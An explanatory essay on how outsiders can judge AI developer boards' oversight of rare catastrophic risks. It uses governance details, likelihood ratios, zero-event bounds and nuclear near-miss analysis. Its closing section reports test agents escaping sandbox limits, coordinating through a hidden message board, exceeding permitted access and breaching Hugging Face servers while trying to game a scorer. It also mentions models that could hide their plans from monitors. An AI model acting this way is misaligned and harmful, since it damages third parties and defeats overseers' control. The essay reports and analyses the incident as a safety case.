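# Judging a Board's Oversight of Rare Catastrophic Risks Without Outcome Evidence

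## What boards oversee at AI developers and what judging them requires

A board of directors appoints and supervises a company's chief executive and can overrule management. Most boards spend their time on strategy, pay, succession and the accounts. At a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, directors are also responsible for keeping the company from causing a catastrophe. Possible catastrophes include large cyberattacks carried out with a model's help, biological or chemical weapons built with it, and loss of human control over AI systems. None of these has happened on a catastrophic scale, and none will if the directors do their work well, which makes their work hard to judge. Outsiders can look at a bank's good and bad loans to judge its board, but a board charged with preventing one irreversible event leaves no such record, so outsiders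 need other evidence of whether its supervision is real.

### Oversight and management

Managers run the company, choosing which model to train, which tests to run on it and when to sell it. Directors pick the managers, set limits for them, ask for their reasons and step in when the reasons are poor. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for risk. A "risk owner" manages a particular risk, the board oversees senior managers' decisions about risk, and a separate audit function, protected from pressure from colleagues, can challenge those decisions. For example, a head of security manages a risk by closing a hole in the company's servers, while a director oversees it by asking why the hole stayed open for three months and holding up the next release until she has an answer.

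Directors do this work part-time and from a distance. Vas Narasimhan, a director of Anthropic, also runs the drug company Novartis; Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Almost everything such directors know about a model comes from the managers they supervise. Suppose engineers test whether a new model can help a novice break into a power company's network, and it gets through six of ten steps. The engineers write up the result with caveats about how much effort they put into getting the model to succeed. A safety team shortens the write-up to a page, and an executive reduces that page to the words "below threshold" on a slide. Everyone involved may have been honest, but the directors still don't know that the model completed six steps, or that another week of effort might have raised the number to eight.

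Directors also need a standard to compare the number with. Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance, meaning a stated probability of a given harm that the company commits not to exceed. In civil aviation, the regulator sets the tolerance at fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Without a set tolerance, managers in effect decide how much risk is acceptable when they choose safeguards, and a director who thinks they have accepted too much has only her own opinion to set against theirs.

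Formal power does not remove this dependence. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. Even so, the episode is a reason not to judge a board's strength by its legal powers.

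### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024. As first announced (OpenAI, 2024), the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Bret Taylor chaired it. The other members were Altman, the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and five of the company's technical leaders, including its chief scientist and its heads of preparedness and security. The committee was therefore meant to review evidence that some of its own members had produced and decisions that Altman had based on it. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

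Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Kolter became chair and that D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. It also reports that the committee gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

The committee's current legal basis dates from October 2025, when OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls this corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. The committee is part of the Foundation's board, and the Foundation describes its remit as covering safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Under a memorandum that the California Attorney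 General (2025) agreed with OpenAI, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware. It ranks highest the requirement that the corporation's directors consider only OpenAI's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, when they decide on safety and security.

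Kolter's own account of the change was more modest. He said, in an interview that O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported, that the agreements largely confirmed authorities the committee already had. He spoke of an ability to "request delays", which is weaker than a power to halt, since a chief executive can turn down a request. (Whether the committee had ever held up a release, he declined to say.)

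These overseers are not fully separate from the business. Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the corporation's, and many directors sit on both. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks people in that position will find it hard not to be dazzled by the prospect of profit. Delaware's attorney general secured a partial remedy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who were not on the corporation's board. Kolter is one such director. He may attend the corporation's board meetings as an observer and see the information on safety decisions that its directors receive, but managers prepare that information.

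Paul Christiano, whose appointment OpenAI announced in September 2026, is another. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He sits on the Foundation's board and the committee, and observes the corporation's board without a vote. He is the committee's fifth member if all four members from 2024 remain, but the Foundation's announcement names only him and Kolter.

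An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but a release does not need its approval. When a release goes ahead without intervention, an outsider cannot tell whether the committee studied the model carefully and was satisfied or never reviewed it.

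### Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders instead placed their safeguard in the choice of directors. The company is also a public benefit corporation, but it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. That number is now four of seven. The shares carry no economic rights, and the trustees hold no equity in Anthropic.

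The company's stock-market listing in November 2026 made the founders a counterweight to the trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. So the trustees pick the majority of the board and the founders can pick the rest.

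The trust has five seats, and four were filled in late October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs it and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move shows that trustees, who hold no shares in the company, can still take jobs there later.

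Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board, and her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a member. Anthropic's announcement of Chris Liddell's appointment lists Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings as the other directors he joined. With Narasimhan, the board has seven members. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official, form the board's safety and risk committee. Anthropic is also using an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee, according to the same report.

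Anthropic's trustees have substantial power that takes time to use. They cannot dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), but they can replace directors, who can then overrule or dismiss him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. It is also unclear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer such a decision to the board. A majority of directors could presumably order a delay, since boards can overrule managers. But OpenAI's committee has a stated power over individual releases, and Frazier could not point to a public document that gives Anthropic's safety and risk committee an equivalent power.

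### Genuine and ceremonial oversight

None of this shows whether either arrangement works. A few days into OpenAI's new structure, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told the Associated Press that its commitments could matter a great deal if the directors took them seriously, or could be "just the words on paper". He did not think anyone knew yet which.

Oversight is genuine if the company's decisions would change when the evidence of danger changed, and ceremonial if it has the forms of supervision, such as meetings and reports, but the decisions would be the same whatever the evidence. To test a decision to release a model, we can ask whether the company would still have released it if the evidence of danger had been much worse. By this definition, strict oversight isn't necessarily genuine, because directors who blocked every release, safe or dangerous, would be paying as little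 attention to the evidence as directors who blocked none.

Cautious managers may hold back a dangerous model on their own, so the decision can follow the evidence even when the directors are not paying attention. To credit the board, an evaluator has to ask whether the directors would have stopped the managers in cases where they would have gone ahead.

When directors approve a release after seeing reassuring evidence, no one can directly observe whether they would have blocked it had the evidence been alarming. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they usually get around it by comparing many cases. A hospital, for example, can compare thousands of patients who took a drug with thousands who did not. But a frontier developer makes only a handful of major releases a year, and strong evidence of catastrophic danger is hopefully rare among them, so in nearly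 every case on record a genuine board and a ceremonial one would both approve the release.

Real boards fall somewhere between purely ceremonial and perfect. For example, directors might stop a release 70% of the time when evidence of danger is strong and 10% of the time when it is weak. The 60-point gap measures how far their decisions follow the evidence, on a scale from zero for a purely ceremonial board to 100 for a perfect one. The gap can also vary from one matter to another. The same directors might readily accept a two-week delay over a cyber risk they understand but resist cancelling a product that investors are waiting for. Dividing boards into two kinds is a simplification that makes the next step easier to follow.

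### How much a sign should count

If nobody can see the thing itself, one has to reason from signs, and the useful question about a sign is how much more often it appears when oversight is genuine. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how probable an observation is if oversight is genuine, divided by how probable it is if oversight is ceremonial. Multiply the odds one gave beforehand by this ratio and the result is the odds one should give now:

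new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer starts with a 25% probability that a certain board is genuine, or odds of 1 to 3. She then learns that last year the directors sent a safety report back and questioned the engineers who had run the tests. She guesses that 60% of genuine boards would do this in a given year, compared with 20% of ceremonial ones. Multiplying her odds by the ratio of these figures, which is 3, gives 1 to 1, or 50%. If she had learned for certain that the directors did not do this, the ratio would have been 40% to 80%, or one half, and her odds would have fallen to 1 to 6, or about 14%.

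Now suppose she learns only that the board has a safety committee, and she thinks 95% of boards of either kind at such companies would have one. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her odds don't change. Even twenty such signs, however impressive, wouldn't change her odds if each were equally common under both kinds of oversight.

The percentages in this example are invented, and real ones will always be partly guesswork because nobody has a set of boards already classified as genuine or ceremonial. Multiplying the ratios is also valid only when each sign adds new information. The minutes of a meeting and a press release about it are closer to one sign than two. The arithmetic is still worth doing roughly, because writing down the second percentage requires asking how often an idle board would have shown the same sign, which admirers of a governance structure tend not to ask.

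Secrecy limits the evidence an outsider can weigh. Aprill complains that companies need not publish much about how they are governed. Christiano, on joining OpenAI's committee, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Results include a clean record, near misses and the verdicts people reach after something has gone wrong. Behaviour includes the committees and policies a company sets up, the disagreements that reach its directors, the releases it delays or cancels, the access its safety staff have to the board, and what independent checkers find.

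## What years without a catastrophe can show

No frontier developer has yet caused a catastrophe, and a company can cite that fact in its board's defence. This record is evidence of good oversight, but its strength depends on how likely the same record would have been under a worse board.

### What zero events rule out

Let p be the probability that a company causes a catastrophe in any one year. Assume for now that p stays the same and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot reject solves

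(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 45%, because a company with a 45% yearly risk would get through five years only about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). A company with a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe each year would get through five years about 13% of the time, which is too often to rule it out. Ten years without a catastrophe lower the limit to 26%, and thirty lower it to 9.5%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 298 years.

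A shortcut comes from taking logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain disaster can be 95% confident that its rate is at most 1%. They give the rule for n above 30, and it is inaccurate for the short records of AI companies. For five years it gives 60%, while the exact formula gives 45%.

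The bound is easy to misread as an estimate. A company that could never cause a catastrophe would also have a bound of 45% after five years. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the bound as the risk, though it may seem cautious, can backfire when the number is used in a later decision, and recommends using everything one knows about the risk instead. For example, an investor who ranks AI companies by their bounds would rate a ten-year-old company (26%) as safer than a five-year-old one (45%), even if the only known difference between them is their age. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticizes using the rule of three to compare medical treatments.

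### The same problem in software and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into this difficulty long before anyone worried about AI companies' boards. Manufacturers were starting to put software in control of aircraft, where the tolerance is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could know that a program was that reliable. They assumed that it fails at some constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about the rate. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

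t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only even odds that the next thousand will also pass without one. Even odds on a billion hours require first observing a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. For a company that has gone five years without a catastrophe, the formula gives a one-in-six chance of one in the sixth year.

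Few people would accept that last figure, because few start with no opinion. Most of their confidence, however, comes from the opinion they started with. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants to conclude that a system's median time to failure is a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. She must already believe the median is close to a million hours before the test begins. By the same argument, anyone who is confident in a board after a few years without a catastrophe must have been nearly as confident before those years, and should be asked why they were.

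*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016) applies the zero-event equation to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet.

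Google's project became Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million in the calculation, though the calculation applies only if nobody dies over that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that Waymo has still driven too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Crashes that cause injuries are common enough to compare, and Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer of them than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

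Waymo could also gain experience faster by putting more cars on the road, and according to Clubic it added 50 million miles in about three months. Boards lack this option because they gain only one year of experience each year.

### Two boards compared

To judge the board, an outsider needs to know how much it changes the company's risk. Suppose that a company with ceremonial oversight has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that genuine oversight would halve this to 0.5%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

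If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% under genuine oversight and 1% under ceremonial oversight, the chance of ten years without one is 0.995^10, or 95.1%, under genuine oversight and 0.99^10, or 90.4%, under ceremonial oversight. The likelihood ratio, the first result divided by the second, is about 1.05. An observer who began with even odds should now put the probability that oversight is genuine at about 51%.

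Each further clean year multiplies the odds by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. At that rate, it would take about 457 clean years to reach a likelihood ratio of 10, which would move the observer from 50% to 91%.

Even if genuine oversight removed the risk completely, ten years without a catastrophe would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.11 and a probability of about 53% that the board's oversight is genuine. A ceremonial board would have a 90% chance of the same record, so the record does little to distinguish the two.

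The record does become more informative when the danger is greater, as the table shows for boards that halve the risk.

| Yearly risk under ceremonial oversight | Yearly risk under genuine oversight | Likelihood ratio after ten clean years | Clean years needed for a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.005 | about 4,600 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.05 | about 457 |
| 10% | 5% | 1.72 | about 43 |
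| 20% | 10% | 3.25 | about 20 |

People who are certain that frontier AI is very dangerous should give boards a lot of credit for a decade without a catastrophe, but hardly anyone is that certain. Suppose an observer thinks the yearly risk under a ceremonial board is equally likely to be 20% or 1%, and again starts with even odds that the board is genuine. After ten years without a catastrophe, her probability that the lower risk was the true one rises from 50% to about 80%, while her probability that the board is genuine rises from 50% to only about 56%. She has mostly learned that the technology was probably less dangerous than she feared, which would explain the clean record under either kind of board.

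A catastrophe is also weaker evidence than people are likely to assume. In the original example, a catastrophe is twice as probable in any given year under ceremonial oversight, so if one happens, it halves the odds that the directors were doing their job. An observer who put that chance at 50% should now put it at 33%, which is still a substantial chance that the company was simply unlucky. It would take about 138 clean years to cancel the change.

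Stronger conclusions require tracing the catastrophe to something the board did or failed to do. Suppose investigators find that the directors had a written warning about the model and approved its release without discussing it. If investigators would find this after 40% of catastrophes under ceremonial boards and 4% of those under genuine ones, the finding multiplies the odds that the board was ceremonial by another ten, to 20 to 1. Most of the evidence then comes from how the directors handled the warning.

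### Why real records are weaker still

All these calculations assume that the risk stays constant, and at a frontier developer it doesn't. Each new model is meant to do things the last one couldn't, and some of those things may be dangerous. Years of safely selling models that could not break into computer networks provide very little evidence about the risk from the first model that can.

Suppose a company's yearly risk of a catastrophe starts at 0.1% and doubles every year as its models improve. It has a 97% chance of getting through the first five years without a catastrophe, but a 29% chance of getting through the next five. A clean record at the end of year five would therefore be a poor guide to what came next. The risk could also fall, if safeguards improved faster than the models' dangerous abilities, and no one could tell from the clean years alone whether it was rising or falling.

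Engineers sometimes build trust in a product by changing it gradually and leaving each version in use long enough to collect a convincing record. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was sensible where feasible, but they were wary of relying on it for software because fixing one fault can introduce another. They cite evidence that in some large systems, fixes eventually become as likely to do harm as good. An AI developer that replaces its best model every few months, with large changes each time, is in a worse position to build trust this way than the manufacturers they had in mind.

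Littlewood and Strigini also considered a manufacturer whose development method has succeeded every time. After n successes in n attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine safe models, that is 10/11, so the tenth has a 9% chance of being unsafe. They thought even this calculation was probably optimistic, because it treats the next product as another draw from the same population.

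The board is also only one of the things that can prevent a catastrophe, so it can't take all the credit for a clean record. Engineers may fix a dangerous model before any director hears of it, a cautious chief executive may cancel it, and criminals who get hold of it may lack the skill to use it. If genuine oversight removed a tenth of the 1% yearly risk instead of half, it would take about 2,280 clean years to reach a likelihood ratio of 10.

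Years may be the wrong thing to count. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish equipment that works continuously from equipment that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. For the second kind, the useful measure is how often it fails when called on. Directors are largely like the second kind, because their power to overrule managers matters most when the managers are about to make a serious mistake. Suppose that in ten years the managers twice tried to release a model that was too dangerous, and the directors stopped them both times. Then n is 2, and the zero-event formula excludes only failure rates above 78% per occasion. If the managers never tried, the ten years did not test this power.

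If a catastrophe would leave no survivors, anyone who examines the record will find it clean. Given that someone is there to look, the probability of a clean record is therefore 100% under either board, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.

Not everyone accepts this reasoning. A prisoner who survives a firing squad can sensibly wonder whether the marksmen missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed his own death. On this view, our survival also needs explaining, and because it was somewhat more probable under good oversight, the original ratio stands. The dispute matters most when a clean record would otherwise be the strongest evidence. The ratio is either 1.05 or 1 in the example with a 1% risk, but either 3.25 or 1 at a 20% risk. The dispute concerns only catastrophes that leave no survivors, so it would not apply to a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals.

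### Pooling the records of many companies

Outsiders could perhaps pool the records of many companies instead of relying on a single company's, as medical researchers do with patients.

Pooling companies' records lowers the upper bound. Suppose twenty AI companies each go ten years without a catastrophe, for a total of 200 company-years. If the companies are alike and independent, the bound on the yearly risk per company falls from 26% to about 1.5%. Another five years without a catastrophe at any of them would bring it to about 1%.

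This is less reassuring for the public than it sounds, though, because people outside the industry care whether any company causes a catastrophe. If each of twenty companies has a 1.5% yearly risk, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 26%. This is the bound we started with, because the world as a whole has still seen only ten years without a catastrophe.

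The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, in the hope that one version would work where another failed. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were hard for every version. AI developers train similar models by similar methods and often use similar tests. If those tests cannot detect a model that hides its abilities, they may fail at every company in the same year. For a cause of failure that all twenty companies share, ten years provide only ten observations, and adding more companies does not increase that number.

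If outsiders list today's AI developers and find that none has caused a catastrophe, they may have left out a company that caused one and was shut down. They can avoid this by drawing up the list at the start of the period and following every company on it.

Even if the companies are independent and the list is complete, it is hard to show by pooling that oversight makes a difference. Kalra and Paddock give a formula for how much driving it takes to show that cars are safer than a known benchmark, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Suppose we somehow knew that companies with ceremonial boards had a yearly risk of 1%, and wanted to show that companies with better boards had a risk of 0.5%. The formula gives about 1,240 company-years, but it uses an approximation that is rough for such rare events. A more exact calculation gives about 2,000. Twenty companies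 would need about 62 years to reach the first figure and 100 to reach the second.

At a yearly risk of 0.5%, those companies would be expected to cause six to ten catastrophes during the study. The evidence that their boards were good would be that they had ten catastrophes where worse boards would have had twenty. No one would run such a study on purpose, and if AI companies caused even one or two catastrophes, governments would probably change the industry so much that the years before and after could not be treated as one sample.

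The result would also be an average for the group. It could show that a certain kind of board tends to reduce risk, but a particular board of that kind might still be ceremonial. Researchers would first have to sort the boards into kinds using evidence other than catastrophes.

Older industries could provide more years of evidence. Boards of nuclear operators, chemical companies and airlines have overseen the risk of rare disasters for decades, and some of those disasters happened. But it is hard to know how far their experience applies to AI developers. Littlewood and Strigini faced the same problem when they asked whether a good record with automatic landing systems should raise confidence in software that controls the whole flight. They found no convincing measure of how similar two software products were, and nobody has a measure of how similar a nuclear operator's board is to an AI developer's.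 We may learn something from the older cases about how directors behave under pressure, but we cannot use them to estimate the chance that OpenAI or Anthropic will cause a catastrophe next year.

Self-driving car companies made progress by counting injuries, which happen often enough to measure, while they waited for enough miles to study deaths. AI developers also have smaller accidents, but these can be evidence about catastrophic risk only to the extent that they share causes with catastrophes.

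## What near misses add

We can learn about a catastrophe from a smaller accident if both would have to get past the same safeguards. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. If one of an airliner's hydraulic systems fails but the backup works and everyone lands safely, engineers can then ask how likely the backup was to fail too.

### From a failed safeguard to a probability

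The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979 to estimate how close events at reactors came to severe core damage. Its staff read plant operators' incident reports and inspectors' findings, and pick out events that could have led to it if more equipment had failed. They then map the failures that happened onto a model of the plant, which lists the sequences of failures that lead to core damage (NRC 1999). They treat the equipment that broke as failed and keep everything else at its usual failure rate. The result is the probability that the remaining failures in a sequence would have happened too.

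Suppose a plant has three safeguards, and core damage requires all three to fail. In ten years the first failed four times, and the others held each time. Tests suggest that the second fails one time in ten when needed and the third one time in a hundred. Each of the four events then had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, and the estimated yearly risk is

(4 × 0.001) / 10 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

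For the same ten clean years, the zero-event formula gives only an upper bound of 26% a year. Most of the improvement over that bound comes from knowing the failure rates of the second and third safeguards, which someone had to measure separately. The estimate also depends on those two safeguards failing independently. If the third always fails when the second does, each event had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in core damage, and the estimate rises to 4% a year.

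The NRC does a similar calculation for equipment that was broken when nobody needed it. NRC records for 2024 include a backup diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania that was out of order for 96 days. If such a plant loses outside power once every 25 years, the chance of losing it in those 96 days was about 1%. If the remaining equipment would then have failed one time in a thousand, the broken generator added about 1 in 100,000 to the risk of core damage. Both rates are illustrative. The NRC counts an event or a fault as a precursor at 1 in a million or higher, and as a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000 or higher.

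Weighting events this way gives a very different result from counting them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and 262 of them passed the one-in-a-million threshold. The three worst, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, each had more than a 1 in 10 chance of leading to core damage, so their probabilities add up to more than 0.3, while those of the 96 mildest add up to less than 0.01.

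Even with all this data, the programme is a poor way to judge one plant. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes the programme's main purpose as estimating the risk from all operating plants together. Thaggard (2021), in *Transmittal of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report*, counted seven precursors in 2020 across more than 90 US reactors, so most plants had none.

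AI developers have no comparable model of how their systems could cause a catastrophe, and nobody has measured how often their remaining safeguards would fail. For now, developers can use the method to ask how close each incident came to catastrophe, but they can't reliably estimate the probability.

### Why lucky escapes reassure people

People often overlook the role of luck in a near miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, had participants, including NASA staff and students, judge a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and in a third ran into a problem that the spacecraft survived by luck. Participants rated the manager about as well after the lucky escape as after the plain success, and much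 worse after the failure.

Dillon and Tinsley also asked people to decide whether a rover on Mars should keep driving through a storm that might wreck it. Those who had learned of earlier lucky escapes chose to drive on more often than those who hadn't, although everyone was told the same odds of damage. Dillon and Tinsley suggested that the escapes made the danger feel smaller without changing people's estimate of its probability.

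When the odds of disaster are unknown, a board can reasonably take some comfort from survival, but it should also take account of any serious fault that occurred. Suppose a spacecraft's design is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A serious fault appears on 10% of missions with a sound design and 60% with an unsound one, and it destroys the spacecraft half the time. If a director hears only that the mission succeeded, she should lower her probability that the design is unsound from 50% to about 42%. If she also learns that a serious fault appeared on that mission and the spacecraft survived by luck, she should raise it to about 86%.

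Directors who read in a summary that a security problem "caused no customer impact and was fixed in two days" may count it as a success. To learn from the incident, they need to know which safeguards failed, which one worked, and whether anyone had planned for it to be the only one left.

### Why counting incidents misleads

An outsider might try to judge a board by how many incidents its company has. But the number she sees is

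incidents reported = incidents that happened × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose company A has 40 dangerous incidents in a year and detects 10 of them, while company B has 12 and detects 11. If both disclose everything they detect, B looks slightly worse, although it had fewer than a third as many incidents and detected nearly all of them.

The same difficulty arises when a company changes its monitoring over time. OpenAI used to run automated monitors of its models' reasoning on many training runs but not on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. It now requires these monitors for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all tests where a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). If OpenAI finds more incidents next year, its models may be behaving worse, or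 the monitors may be catching incidents it used to miss.

A fall in the count is also hard to interpret. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their warning that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, if staff become afraid to raise problems, the number of recorded incidents could fall while the danger stays the same.

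Small incidents may also have different causes from the catastrophe a board is meant to prevent. When agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) break out of a test, a company can learn about its barriers, but very little about whether a customer could use its model to design a pathogen, which requires no break-out. OpenAI warned that future incidents may not resemble the one at Hugging Face.

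A record of incidents also leaves out whatever a model hides. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote their plans openly in their reasoning. A more capable model that concealed its plans might cause a large incident without any small ones first. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

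### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did real damage, so the breach was a near miss only in the sense that it fell short of a catastrophe. It is the best-documented case so far of the early warnings an AI developer had and how its staff responded.

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to find out what its models could do at their most dangerous. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted internally and that did have internet access.

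The trouble began in training, two months before the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began to reply, which turned the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make Artifactory fetch pages from the internet for them. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

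On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. Investigating the next day, responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses, rebuilt it and told its developer about the flaw. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know the message board existed or understand why communication among agents mattered. Responders had identified the board only eight days earlier. Cyber tests resumed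 on 7 July.

Shortly after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents were back on the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The fullest account of what the agents did next is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of the three work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents to analyse them. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

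Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon found another way to generate the correct flags, but their reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues believe OpenAI's version ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

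On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them. Early on 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on a server for the first time. In under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

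OpenAI's own safeguards did not end the attack, which may have stopped by luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but thought some outside process had probably killed the agents.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, not knowing its own agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were now breaking into its own systems, and on 20 July they found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face. That was eight weeks after the internal team's observation in May and a week after the attack ended. OpenAI made the link public on 21 July.

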